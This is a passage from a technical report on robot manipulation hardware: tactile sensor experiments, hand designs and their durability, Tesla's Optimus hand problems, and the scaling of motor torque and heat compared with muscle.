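Reaching into an opaque bag is a similar problem. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) used it in the cleanest comparison so far. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, put two cheap pressure pads on a gripper's fingers. For each task, they trained policies with and without the pads on the same set of about 200 successful demonstrations, and they ran 1,000 trials in all. On three tasks, they also switched the wrist camera on and off, though the robot always had two other cameras. Each figure in the table comes from 60 trials.

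| Task | No pads, no wrist camera | Wrist camera only | Pads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

The wrist camera improved success about half as much as the pads did. So a camera does pick up some information about contact, as Holson says, but it misses a lot, as Brooks says. The pads mattered less where the robot could see what it was doing. They made no difference to placing a rigid block, which succeeded 60% of the time either way, but they raised success at pushing a straw through a lid from 43% to 65%, even though the hole was in plain view. On two of the three tasks, using both the pads and the wrist camera was no better than using the pads alone. Yang and colleagues can't explain this, but they trained each policy only once, so chance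 may be part of the reason.

Each pad had 512 sensing points, so the whole gripper had about as many as one human fingertip has receptors. The pads measured pressure but not shear. If such crude sensors can nearly quadruple success at reaching into a bag, robots may need only a much simpler sense of touch than humans have.

Other groups have also found large gains from touch. In *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model controlling two hands with 22 degrees of freedom each succeeded 65% of the time with touch and 42% without, over six tasks with 16 trials of each. In *TacPAC* (2026), removing touch cut success on five tasks from 64% to 22%, with 20 trials of each. That drop probably exaggerates the value of touch, because a model designed around touch can perform poorly without it. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, using only cameras, succeeded 36% of the time on the same tasks and beat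 one policy that had touch.

Adding touch can make a robot perform worse. When Niu and colleagues fed touch readings into π0.5, its average over twelve tasks fell from 17% to 6%. Three other studies compared simply adding touch with designing the model around it: *Learning to Feel the Future* (2025), *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) and *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

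| Study | Real-robot tasks | Without touch | Touch simply added | Model designed around touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Feel the Future* | 4 | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| *ForeTac-VLA* | 4 | 59% | 69% | at least 81% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling* | 5 | 26% | 42% | 70% |

In two of these studies, much of the extra gain came from training the model to predict upcoming touch readings. In *ForeTac-VLA*, prediction added only about one percentage point, and the way the network combined touch with vision mattered more.

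These results are mixed evidence for Brooks's point about front ends. Yang and colleagues did almost no special engineering; they turned the pad readings into small grey pictures and fed them to a network first trained on photographs. But when *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) tried much the same method with a similar pad, the robot succeeded at picking up cans 45% of the time, compared with 75% for cameras alone and 85% for touch with a simpler network. How engineers prepare the signal clearly matters, but nobody seems to have found a method that works everywhere.

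Brooks's claim that nobody can record touch is becoming out of date. Niu and colleagues recorded 100 hours of touch and video together while people steered a robot through 22 basic movements with more than 200 objects. Adding these recordings to a model already trained on about 23,000 hours of human video raised its average on the six tasks from 45% to 65%. Touch recordings are still very scarce compared with video, of which Dyna Robotics has a million hours, but a robot may not need many of them.

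Robots may be able to manage with less touch data, or with touch sensors only during training. *SimpleTouch* (2026) skipped large-scale touch training and still averaged 71% success on four real tasks, ahead of a policy that had received it. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy trained with touch but run with only cameras averaged 77.5% on four simulated tasks. A company using this method could keep its delicate sensors in the laboratory, although success fell by 19 percentage points in tests that changed the camera conditions.

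Nearly all of these researchers chose tasks where touch ought to help, so the average gain over a day of housework would be smaller. Even with touch, Niu and colleagues' robot scored only 47% at opening a lock and 35% at screwing in a light bulb.

### How touch sensors work, and why few have left the laboratory

Most touch sensors have a soft surface and a way to measure how it deforms. The prices and specifications in the table are for products that Zorin and colleagues tested, none of which was a capacitive sensor.

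| Type | How it works | What one sensor provides | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Pressure changes the electrical resistance of a material | From a single number to a grid of 384 pressure points | $5–35 |
| Capacitive | Pressure moves two electrodes closer together, which changes the charge they store | Pressure or bending | – |
| Piezoelectric | A disc produces a voltage when it vibrates | Vibration, 44,100 readings a second, but no steady pressure | $27 |
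| Magnetic | Chips track magnets inside a soft block as it deforms | Pressure and shear at five points | $35 |
| Camera-based gel | A tiny camera films the inside of a soft skin | 320 × 240 pixels of pressure and shear, up to 120 times a second | $965 |

Camera-based touch sensors date back to the 1960s, when engineers at MIT filmed the inside of a flexible skin with a television camera, according to Lepora. Smartphones later made small cameras cheap. These sensors can also greatly reduce the computing needed to control a robot hand. University of Bristol's *World at their fingertips* reports that OpenAI once used a cage of 19 cameras and more than 6,000 processors to learn to control one. By 2024, four university teams had used touch sensors and desktop computers to make robot hands turn toys and pass rods.

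A camera-based fingertip has far more pixels than a human fingertip has receptors, but more detail didn't help in Zorin and colleagues' tests. When the robot had to turn a container while keeping it on the table, it succeeded 80% of the time with a $5 sensor that gives a single number and 70% with the $965 one. With only ten trials each, that is effectively a tie. At inserting a plug, a microphone raised success from 20% to 70%, while a pressure grid raised it only from 10% to 30%. Some of a sensor's benefit may come from its rubber surface. With the signal switched off, robots whose sensors had grippy surfaces moved cans successfully 81% of the time, compared with 63% for slippery ones.

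Wear is a bigger obstacle to using touch sensors in factories than price, since ten of the cheaper fingertips would cost only about $350. Zaki Hussein, who founded the sensor company Touchlab, explains in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) that a rigid sensor distorts the force it measures, so the surface has to be both soft and durable. Zorin and colleagues' main repeatability test pressed most of the sensors 60 times. At the pace of Galbot's pharmacy robot, 90 items an hour, a gripper would close 60 times in 40 minutes, and about 650,000 times a year if it worked 20 hours a day. A microphone should last longer than most sensors because it sits beneath the surface that wears out.

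Wiring gets harder as the sensors cover more of the hand. A grid of 12 rows and 32 columns can read 384 points through 44 wires, one for each row and column. A single grid with 17,000 points would need about 260 wires, and they would all have to bend with the fingers. Putting chips in the fingers cuts the number of wires but adds electronics that have to be protected from knocks.

Tactile sensors are also hard to keep calibrated. The pressure grid's resting signal drifted during Zorin and colleagues' tests, and Yang and colleagues found that it changed when they replaced a pad. A policy trained on one pad's signal for 2 newtons may therefore respond wrongly to the same force on another pad. Niu and colleagues had similar trouble with drift between devices, and their hands had no dense sensing in the palm. A company with a thousand robots would have to recalibrate every fingertip it replaced,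 or train policies that can tolerate the differences.

The lack of a standard touch sensor may slow progress the most. Any camera produces an image, so almost anyone's video can help train almost anyone's robot. A recording from a magnetic fingertip is much less useful to a robot with a pressure grid, and hardly useful at all to one with a microphone. Hussein says it is still not settled which type to use. Until a few designs become standard, each company has to collect most of its own touch data. This part of Brooks's argument has held up best. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, keeps his forecast that dexterous hands won't be generally available before 2030.

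Shadow Robot sells one of the best-known dexterous hands. About 200 are in use, mostly by researchers, according to Capital Business' *Get a grip* (2026). When ARIA asked Rich Walker, a director of the company, what would count as real progress, he chose "lids on things". He said a robot might unscrew one medicine bottle in a carefully arranged demonstration, but doing it reliably with bottles of different sizes and materials is much harder.

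## Why robot hands are hard to build, and whether simple grippers will do

An adult's hand weighs roughly half a kilogram, and it can crush a drinks can, thread a needle and survive decades of knocks. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that the most complete models of the human hand have 20 to 25 degrees of freedom, with four for each finger and four or five for the thumb. The often-quoted figure of 27 includes wrist movements.

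A robot hand of that size needs a motor and gears for every joint that moves independently, as well as bearings, wires, sensors and a soft skin. The Wuji Hand, from the Chinese company Wuji Tech, has 20 independent joints and a skeleton of just under 600 grams. That leaves 30 grams per joint for everything, not much more than the weight of an AA battery. A heavier hand could have stronger motors, but the arm would have to hold it up. Holding an extra half-kilogram out 60 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 3 newton-metres of continuous torque at the shoulder.

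Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, told IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture (Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). The two main designs put the motors in different places and wear out in different ways.

### Motors in the forearm

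The strongest muscles that bend a person's fingers are in the forearm, and tendons connect them to the fingers through the wrist. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a British research hand, copies this arrangement with motors and cords. So does the current hand of Tesla's Optimus.

If a fingertip 9 centimetres from the knuckle presses with 15 newtons, the knuckle needs 1.35 newton-metres of torque (15 × 0.09). A tendon that passes 1 centimetre from the joint's axis must then pull with 135 newtons, nine times the force at the fingertip.

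The motor has to pull even harder because the tendon rubs against everything it bends around. The tension at the motor is T_motor = T_finger × e^(μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. If μ is 0.1 and the bends add up to half a turn, the motor has to pull with 185 newtons to close the finger.

Friction helps once the finger stops moving, because the motor then has to pull with only 99 newtons to hold it there. *CRAFT* (2026) compared a tendon hand with one that had motors at the joints, using the same model of motor in both. The tendon hand could hold larger loads with less motor effort. But friction also lets the pull vary between 99 and 185 newtons without the finger moving, so the motor's current is a poor guide to what the finger is touching.

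Tendons also stretch. If a 30-centimetre tendon lengthens by half a percent, the knuckle turns by about 9 degrees and the fingertip moves by more than a centimetre, which is far too much for threading a needle unless the controller corrects for it. Because a tendon can only pull, each joint may need two, or 40 for a 20-joint hand. *PACT* (2026) describes an arrangement that needs only one more tendon than joints in each finger, which would cut the number to 25 for a hand with five four-jointed fingers. The tendons still all have to pass through the wrist. If one passes 5 millimetres from the wrist's axis, bending the wrist by 45 degrees can unintentionally curl the finger by more than 20 degrees.

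Other parts of a tendon-driven hand can break before the tendon does. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a low-cost hand that opened and closed more than 400,000 times without a cable failing, though apparently it wasn't gripping anything. *ORCA* (2025) describes another that grasped an object 2,250 times in two and a half hours, with fans to cool its motors. In a longer durability test of the ORCA hand, reported in Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the silicone skin on two fingertips started to degrade after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires in three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. The tendons also needed manual tightening after prolonged use.

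### Motors in the fingers

Wuji and several other Chinese makers put a small motor at each joint instead. *Wuji Robotic Hand*, a page from the reseller MyBotShop, describes motors inside each segment of each finger. The industry calls this direct drive, although a gearbox usually connects the motor to the joint.

The knuckle still needs 1.35 newton-metres, but a motor about as wide as a pencil now has to supply it. If that motor can hold 0.003 newton-metres without overheating, the gears have to multiply its torque 450 times, even ignoring friction. A forearm motor ten times as strong, winding its tendon onto a spool with a 5-millimetre radius, would need gears that multiply its torque only about 31 times. The last gear in the finger also carries the full load. If its teeth meet 5 millimetres from the joint's axis, they press on each other with 270 newtons, about the weight of 27 kilograms,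 and each tooth may be only half a millimetre thick.

Knocks are worse for these gears than steady loads. When a finger hits a table, the impact pushes back through the gears against the motor, whose resistance to being turned this way rises with the square of the gear ratio. At 450 to 1, the finger hardly moves, so the gear teeth bear the force. The latest Atlas hand has joints that move when something hits them, according to Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026). Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* describes a hand that can detect a collision at 1.23 metres per second and change how it controls the fingers to absorb the force.

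This design has no tendons to stretch or cross the wrist, so the controller can track each finger's position much more accurately, and the hand can go on almost any arm. In the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) lists the design's main weaknesses as heat, modest finger force and the cost of 16 to 20 tiny motors.

A simpler type of hand moves its fingers with rigid rods, called linkages. Linkage hands are stiff, durable and cheap, and Pei reports that most of the first humanoids put to use have them. They typically have six motors for 11 or 12 joints, so some joints can't move independently.

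### Why counting joints misleads

Most people can't bend the last joint of a finger without also bending the middle one. Engineers copy this by linking two joints with a rod or tendon, so that one follows the other. This saves a motor but limits the fingertip to moving along a curve, whereas two independent joints would let it reach any point within an area.

Makers can therefore advertise very different numbers for the same hand. The Shadow hand has 24 degrees of freedom but only 20 independent movements, according to Shadow Robot's *Our Roadmap to Useful Robotics* (2016). The Pisa/IIT SoftHand, a research hand, has 19 joints and one motor. Its fingers wrap around objects of many shapes, but its designers didn't intend it to move an object within its grasp.

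Some of the larger numbers are inconsistent. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports the launch of a hand with "47 degrees of mobility", 42 of them independent, and 21 actuators. Twenty-one motors can't drive 42 joints independently. Perhaps each actuator contains two motors, or the joint count is for a pair of hands, as Abuelsamen suspects of another maker's figure.

Extra joints seem to help up to a point. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved a stable grasp 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Gains diminished beyond 23 degrees of freedom. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21, so it stood to benefit from this result, and Pei notes that the study wasn't a controlled academic experiment.

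Another common test is how many of 33 standard grasps a hand can form. Several cheap hands can now form all 33, including BiDexHand, whose peak fingertip force averages only 2.14 newtons. Two such fingertips could pinch and lift about 220 grams, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5.

### What the hands on sale can do

Jointed hands have become much cheaper. Wevolver's *How much does a robot hand cost* prices the full Shadow hand at €110,000, including installation and training, or roughly €5,000 per degree of freedom. Even a two-finger version costs about €45,000. Humanoid.Guide's *WUJI HAND 2* lists the newer Wuji hand at $16,000, and Unitree's 22-joint hand costs less than half as much. Dashes in the table mark figures missing from these sources.

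| Hand | Design | Independent joints | Force | Weight | Cycles | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | Tendons | 20 | – | About 4.3 kg with forearm | – | €110,000 | Pei; Wevolver |
| Wuji Hand | Motors in fingers | 20 | Over 15 N at the fingertip | Under 600 g | Over 300,000 | $16,000 (Hand 2) | MyBotShop; Humanoid.Guide |
| Unitree Dex5-S | Motors in hand | 22 | – | 620 g | – | About $6,500 | Pei |
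| Honda | Own design | 16 | 50 N at the fingertip for 150 seconds | – | Over 450,000 | – | Honda |
| Linkerbot O6 | Linkages | 6 | Over 3 kg per finger | – | – | About $930 | Pei |

Nearly all these figures come from the makers, and nobody else has checked them. Abuelsamen found that "fingertip force" can refer to six different measurements, from the force of a pinch between two fingers to the force needed to pull a finger open.

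If the force figures are right, the Wuji hand would struggle to open the stiff jam jar described earlier. Five fingertips pressing on the lid with 15 newtons each, at a friction coefficient of 0.5, could apply about 1.3 newton-metres of the 3 needed to open it. Four fingertips on Honda's hand, pressing with 50 newtons each, could apply 3.5, which is just enough.

Wear is a bigger problem than price. According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day and leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, so a hand would reach its rating in one to two months. At the slower pace of Galbot's pharmacy robot, a 300,000-cycle hand would last about five and a half months. Pei cautions that a hand's actual lifespan also depends on the load. Some companies that install robots report popular hands failing after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Honda's test is more reassuring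 because it included 24,000 lifts of a 5-kilogram weight, but that is only about three days of warehouse work.

### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla has more money and engineers than most hand makers, yet hands have delayed its Optimus robot for well over a year. It planned to build at least 5,000 of the robots in 2025 but dropped that goal, partly because of the hands, according to Heise's *Optimus Bot*. DIGITIMES reported that by July 2025 Tesla had moved the hand's motors into the forearm to make the fingers more precise, which made the robot heavier. According to Electrek, Tesla told its suppliers that year that the hands could carry too little, parts that transmitted force wore out quickly, and some joint motors overheated. The company was testing at least three approaches to the hand. In October, TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall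 Assembly* (2025) relayed a report that assembly had stopped temporarily, leaving Tesla with a stock of partly built robots.

The next version, Optimus V3, has 22 degrees of freedom in each hand and 25 actuators in each forearm, according to analyses of Tesla's patents that Pei cites. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that output had risen about tenfold but that the hands were among the parts causing trouble on the production line. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată* adds from that report that the hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, and that workers still do much of the assembly manually because the machines don't always line the parts up correctly. Some touch sensors have also failed. For the version after V3, Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that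 holds the touch sensors, so that it can replace them without replacing the hand.

Those reports rely on unnamed sources, but Tesla has since confirmed the main point. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest hardware areas and said the reliability of custom gears was still a concern. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue and said Tesla also had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use.

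A lifetime of about a month may be realistic. Particle News' *Tesla pushes back Optimus design freeze* summarises a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, in which someone in Tesla's supply chain said that hands used for training in parcel sorting lasted about six weeks and cost over $6,000 each. This is a second-hand account of one anonymous source. Still, six weeks at a warehouse's pace would be 336,000 to 420,000 grasps, which is about what makers claim for their best hands. Replacements at that rate would cost roughly $52,000 a year for each of a robot's two hands.

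### Whether the best hands match human ones

The Hindustan Times claims that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity. Brooks said in September 2025 that no jointed hand had the robustness, force or lifetime for industrial work. Both could be right, because a very dexterous hand can still break after a few hours of use.

There is good evidence for dexterity of the first kind. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a hand from the AgiBot spin-off Agilink that learned from a master embroiderer to thread a needle, stitch and split strands of silk, a task many people would find difficult. Honda's hand can also thread a needle, tighten a tiny screw and cut with scissors.

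Brooks doesn't accept that such films show much dexterity either. He says a hand that does one task in a video generally can't do others, whereas any eight-year-old can do all fifteen of Holson's original tasks. But this is at least partly a complaint about the policy. If a hand can do a job when a person controls it remotely, the hardware is evidently good enough for that job. Boston Dynamics showed the new Atlas hand holding a drill, pulling its trigger and changing the bit under remote control, so the missing part is a policy that can do the same.

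Brooks's claim about durability is harder to rebut. IEEE Spectrum reached much the same conclusion a year later, writing that hands with all their parts packed into a human-sized shape are good only for research and demonstrations for now. Figure reported that the forearm was the most common point of failure in its BMW pilot, where the robot did one fairly simple job. Honda's figures are the best counter-evidence because they cover force and endurance as well as fine movement, but they come from Honda's own tests. It would be much more convincing if one pair of hands lasted through a year of paid shifts.

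### What a simple gripper can do

These difficulties matter less if robots can work without jointed fingers. Engineers developed the parallel gripper in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant kind of robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. A gripper may need only one motor, and that motor can be large because it doesn't have to fit inside a finger. An industrial gripper is probably better than a hand with 20 joints for opening the jam jar, because it can easily squeeze the lid with the required 86 newtons while the robot turns its wrist to unscrew it.

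The training data is the best evidence of what grippers can do under remote control. Before Physical Intelligence's robots could do any of Holson's tasks, from using a key to washing a greasy pan, people had to do them through the robots' pincers. Operators turned a sock inside out at least 176 times, so the trained robot's failures at that task came mostly from its control policy, and a better hand might not have helped much. With the da Vinci robot, surgeons can even stitch tissue using instruments that end in two small jaws.

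People are also bad at guessing which jobs need fingers. Holson found that pincers could do several tasks at which he had expected them to fail, although they couldn't manage the dress shirt or peel an orange without a tool.

Grippers are bad at changing how they hold an object. Abuelsamen writes that a gripper can "hold almost anything and reorient almost nothing". To turn a screwdriver the right way round, the robot has to put it down and pick it up again, or pass it to the other arm. A hand that could turn the screwdriver in its fingers would avoid these extra grasps, which take time and can fail. If each grasp succeeds 99% of the time, a job with ten extra grasps will fail at one of them about 10% of the time.

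The drill is harder, because a gripper holding the handle has no finger left for the trigger. A second gripper could pull the trigger, but then the robot has no hand free to hold the piece being drilled. Sorting a hand of playing cards without showing them, which is on Holson's second list, poses a similar problem. In a factory, engineers can bolt the drill to the robot's wrist and switch it on electronically. A household robot has to use the tools already in the home, so it needs fingers more.

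Boston Dynamics has settled on something in between, a hand with three fingers, a thumb and 13 degrees of freedom, up from seven in its previous Atlas gripper. According to Infobae, the company left out the little finger because the benefits didn't justify three more degrees of freedom, with their motors, power use and possible failures. Some of its staff spent a day with their own little finger strapped to the next one to see whether they missed it. The company's *Ask a Roboticist* explains that a hand for Atlas has to lift heavy objects and survive the robot hitting a table or falling over. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* suggests that three fingers might be plenty for a factory, while Figure and other companies that want to sell household robots think they need more.

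Companies may want human-like hands for their data even where a gripper could do the job. The first-person video they collect shows five fingers at work, and Pei cites a result that the same human data is more helpful to a robot that is more human-like. Gripper companies can have people work with hand-held grippers, as Xiaomi did, but they can't make as much use of ordinary video. Jointed hands therefore have an advantage in learning new jobs, though grippers are still much more durable. Pei expects the market to split accordingly, with hands that have 6 to 12 degrees of freedom used for fast industrial grasping and hands that have 20 to 22 used for research, data collection and general-purpose humanoids.

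## Motors: torque, heat and the limits of size

A robot arm can be strong enough to lift a box and still be unable to hold it for long, because its motors overheat. Torque is proportional to the current in a motor's copper windings, but the heat is proportional to the current squared, so a motor that holds twice the load gives off four times the heat. Engineers describe a motor by its motor constant, K, which is the torque it produces per square root of a watt of heat:

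heat = (torque / K)²

Suppose a robot holds a 10-kilogram box 60 centimetres in front of its shoulder. The shoulder joint needs 59 newton-metres of torque (10 × 9.8 × 0.6). If the gears multiply the motor's torque 30 times and friction takes 15% of it, the motor has to supply 2.3 newton-metres (59 / (30 × 0.85)). A motor with a constant of 0.35 newton-metres per root watt gives off about 43 watts of heat at that torque.

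How hot an actuator gets depends on how easily its heat escapes. If it warms by 1.5 degrees for each watt of heat, then at 43.5 watts it settles about 65 degrees above room temperature, or at 90°C in a 25°C room. Doubling the load would quadruple the heat to about 174 watts and bring the actuator to 260 degrees above room temperature, which would ruin the insulation on the windings.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The four-kilogram arm from the jar example adds 12 newton-metres of torque, which raises the heat by about 45%. Copper's resistance also rises by about 0.4% per degree, so the 65 degrees would be nearly 90. But friction in the gears helps hold the load once the arm stops moving, as it does in a tendon-driven finger, and this could roughly halve the heat.

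*RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real arm close to this example, built at KAIST, a South Korean university. Its shoulder and elbow use four actuators of 1.5 kilograms each, which warm by 1.1 to 1.6 degrees per watt of heat. In a room at 20°C they can shed 28 to 43 watts without passing 80°C, which lets them hold 47 to 64 newton-metres indefinitely. So a good modern shoulder can just about hold 10 kilograms at that distance, with little or no torque left to support the arm's own weight.

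### Peak and continuous torque

The same actuators can produce 180 newton-metres, about three times their continuous torque, but only for 26 seconds. At that torque they generate roughly ten times as much heat, much faster than it can escape. The arm could move a 20-kilogram load around for a minute, but its continuous payload is 5 kilograms.

At moderate loads, overheating takes much longer. Going by Kim and colleagues' measurements, an upper-arm actuator takes 14 to 20 minutes to reach 63% of its eventual temperature rise. It would complete only about a fifth of the rise during a four-minute film, such as Figure's of a humanoid performing 61 actions. Kim and colleagues had their arm move 5 kilograms around for 25 minutes, but even that would complete only about three quarters of the rise. However, their temperature model, which matched the measurements closely, predicts that the arm could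 have continued.

Rests between lifts reduce a motor's heating a lot, because over a long job the heat depends on the average of the squared torque. If each lift is short, a robot that holds 20 kilograms for a quarter of the time and nothing for the rest heats its shoulder motor as much as one that holds 10 kilograms continuously.

Moving an empty arm also produces heat. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019) reports that the motors of Blue, a low-cost research arm, used a total of 20 watts during ordinary movement with no load. With a fan running, the shoulder motors could shed 40 watts continuously, which let the arm hold only half a kilogram at full stretch.

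### What a higher gear ratio costs

Changing the gear ratio in the first example from 30 to 60 would halve the torque the motor has to supply and cut its heat from 43 watts to 11. The drawback is that the rotor's inertia, its resistance to a change of speed, is multiplied at the joint by the square of the ratio, as it is in a geared finger.

Kim and colleagues' upper-arm actuator has a gear ratio of 22, and its rotor adds about 0.058 kg·m² of inertia at the joint, only 12% of the inertia of a uniform four-kilogram arm 60 centimetres long. With a ratio of 100, the same rotor would add 1.2 kg·m², two and a half times the arm's own inertia. Such an arm would hit a table much harder than you would expect from its weight, and the gear teeth would take the shock.

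A bigger motor with a lower gear ratio doesn't avoid this problem, because it has more inertia to begin with. *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators*, a post on motor design, shows that if two motors of similar construction produce the same torque at the joint and the same heat, the inertia felt there is also the same, whatever the gear ratios. In a test of this on one manufacturer's catalogue, the inertia varied by a factor of only about 1.5, apart from a few very short motors, although the motors' masses and gear ratios varied about a hundredfold. The calculation ignores the mass and friction of the gears, which make high ratios worse in practice. It also ignores the smaller motor's smaller surface, which makes it run hotter.

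Robot designers mostly choose between three kinds of drive.

| Drive | How it works | Typical ratio | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave gear | An oval plug flexes a thin toothed cup inside a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth | 50 to 160 | Very precise and compact | High friction, and shocks can damage the thin cup |
| Low-ratio drive | A wide motor turns one simple set of gears | 6 to 10 | The joint gives way when something pushes it | The motor runs hot when it holds a load |
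| Roller screw | Threaded rollers turn the motor's rotation into a straight push | About 60 in the example below | Strong and tolerant of shocks | Needs very precise grinding, and the joint needs a lever |

A screw that advances 5 millimetres per turn and pushes on a lever 5 centimetres from the joint gives the equivalent of a gear ratio of about 63 (2π × 50 / 5). Tesla has used roller screws in Optimus. Industrial arms often use strain-wave gears because the arms rarely hit anything and have to return to the same spot thousands of times. A robot that wipes tables and opens cupboards touches things all day, which favours lower gear ratios.

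Kim and colleagues' gear ratio of 22 is a compromise. Their gears pass on about 90% of the power when the motor drives the joint and 84% when something pushes the joint back. The arm hammered in ten nails with 70 blows and no visible damage. That is encouraging, but a working robot might take that many knocks in a day.

Another approach is to change the ratio as the joint bends. The elbow of the same arm has a linkage that gives more torque when bent and more speed when straight, and *Explosive Output to Enhance Jumping Ability* describes a humanoid knee that also varies its ratio. A more unusual design connects the motor to the joint through a clutch filled with a fluid that stiffens in a magnetic field. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* explains that the clutch slips above its maximum torque. That should protect the gears from a blow,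 but it also prevents the joint from briefly exceeding its rated torque, which an ordinary motor can do.

### Why small motors suffer

Halving every dimension of a motor reduces its continuous torque by a factor of about eleven. Let L be the motor's size and J the current density, the current per unit area of copper.

1. The magnetic force on the windings is proportional to J times their volume, and it acts at a distance from the axis that grows with L. Torque is therefore proportional to J × L³ × L, or J × L⁴.
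2. Heat is proportional to J² times the volume of copper, or J² × L³.
3. The heat escapes through the surface, so for the same temperature rise it can only grow with L².
4. J² × L³ therefore has to be proportional to L², which makes J proportional to 1/√L. A smaller motor can run at a higher current density, but not high enough to make up for its size.
5. Putting this into the first step gives a torque proportional to L³·⁵. Halving L divides the torque by 2³·⁵, or 11.3.

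The post on motor design reaches the same exponent in a different way. In its scaling rule, torque is proportional to the motor's radius times the square root of its mass times the square root of its heat. These three factors grow as L, L¹·⁵ and L, so torque again grows as L³·⁵. The rule fits most of the catalogue reasonably well, from motors of 16 grams to about a kilogram.

Measurements also support the cooling assumption. The post's author suggests that a surface in still air loses 10 to 20 watts per square metre for each degree. Kim and colleagues' upper-arm actuator is a cylinder 10 centimetres wide and 8.3 centimetres long, with a surface area of about 0.042 square metres. At 15 watts per square metre per degree, it would warm by 1.6 degrees per watt, which is the top of the range they measured.

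Studies disagree on whether a motor's torque scales with its size to the power of 3.5. Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, found published exponents from 3 to 5, depending on what each study assumed about magnetism, current and cooling. Halving a motor's size could therefore divide its torque by anything from 8 to 32.

A half-size motor produces an eleventh of the torque but weighs an eighth as much, so its torque per kilogram falls by only about 30%. A half-size robot may hold up its own arms more easily than the full-size one. If it is an exact copy, its arms weigh an eighth as much and are half as long, so holding them up takes a sixteenth of the torque, and its motors can still produce an eleventh.

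But opening a jar takes the same torque however small the motor is, so the weakness of small motors matters most in hands and wrists. Motors there must also be narrow, which reduces their torque further. *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) notes that continuous torque per kilogram rises in proportion to the radius at which the magnets act on the windings. Designers therefore like wide, flat motors, which fit in a shoulder but not in a finger. They can make up the lost torque with a higher gear ratio, but smaller gears are also weaker. According to *Design, Manufacturing, Tribology, and Performance of Microgears and Microgear Trains*, the force that a gear tooth can bear is proportional to the square of its size, so a half-size tooth can bear a quarter as much.

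### How motors compare with muscle

Robot actuators lag far behind muscle in speed of response, control and force for their size, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. The claim about force looks out of date for large joints.

Muscle typically pulls with about 20 newtons per square centimetre of cross-section, according to *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles*. A 1.5-kilogram muscle that is 20 centimetres long has a cross-section of about 70 square centimetres, so it can pull with about 1,400 newtons. If it acts 4 centimetres from the joint, it produces about 57 newton-metres of torque. Kim and colleagues' actuator also weighs 1.5 kilograms and has a peak torque of 180 newton-metres.

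The motor's advantage in endurance is even larger. People can hold a load indefinitely only if it takes less than about 15% of their maximum strength, a rule that Kim and colleagues take from research on human fatigue. They put the shoulder strength of an above-average man at 115 newton-metres, so he can sustain about 17. Holding out his own arm at full stretch takes nearly 13 of those, leaving enough to hold about 600 grams in his hand. The robot's shoulder can sustain 47 newton-metres or more, but it was tested in a cool room, without a hand or a humanoid body attached.

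Motors also compare well with muscle on power per kilogram. If one of these actuators can sustain its rated 56 newton-metres at half its top speed, it delivers about 240 watts per kilogram. A good cyclist with 15 kilograms of leg muscle might keep up 300 watts for an hour, which is 20 watts per kilogram of that muscle.

Muscle's advantages are that it is soft, repairs itself, and is cooled by the blood that feeds it. It also loses less torque than a motor does when scaled down. Halving a muscle's dimensions divides its torque by eight, because its cross-section falls to a quarter and its lever arm to a half. McKinsey makes its claim about muscle while discussing hands, where the claim is easier to defend.

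A kilogram of body fat provides about 13 times as much work as a kilogram of lithium-ion cells, even though muscle is less efficient than a motor. The fat stores about 37 megajoules and the cells about 0.9. Muscle turns only about a quarter of the energy it uses into movement, while a geared motor can convert 80%, but this doesn't make up for the difference in stored energy.

### Overheating in practice

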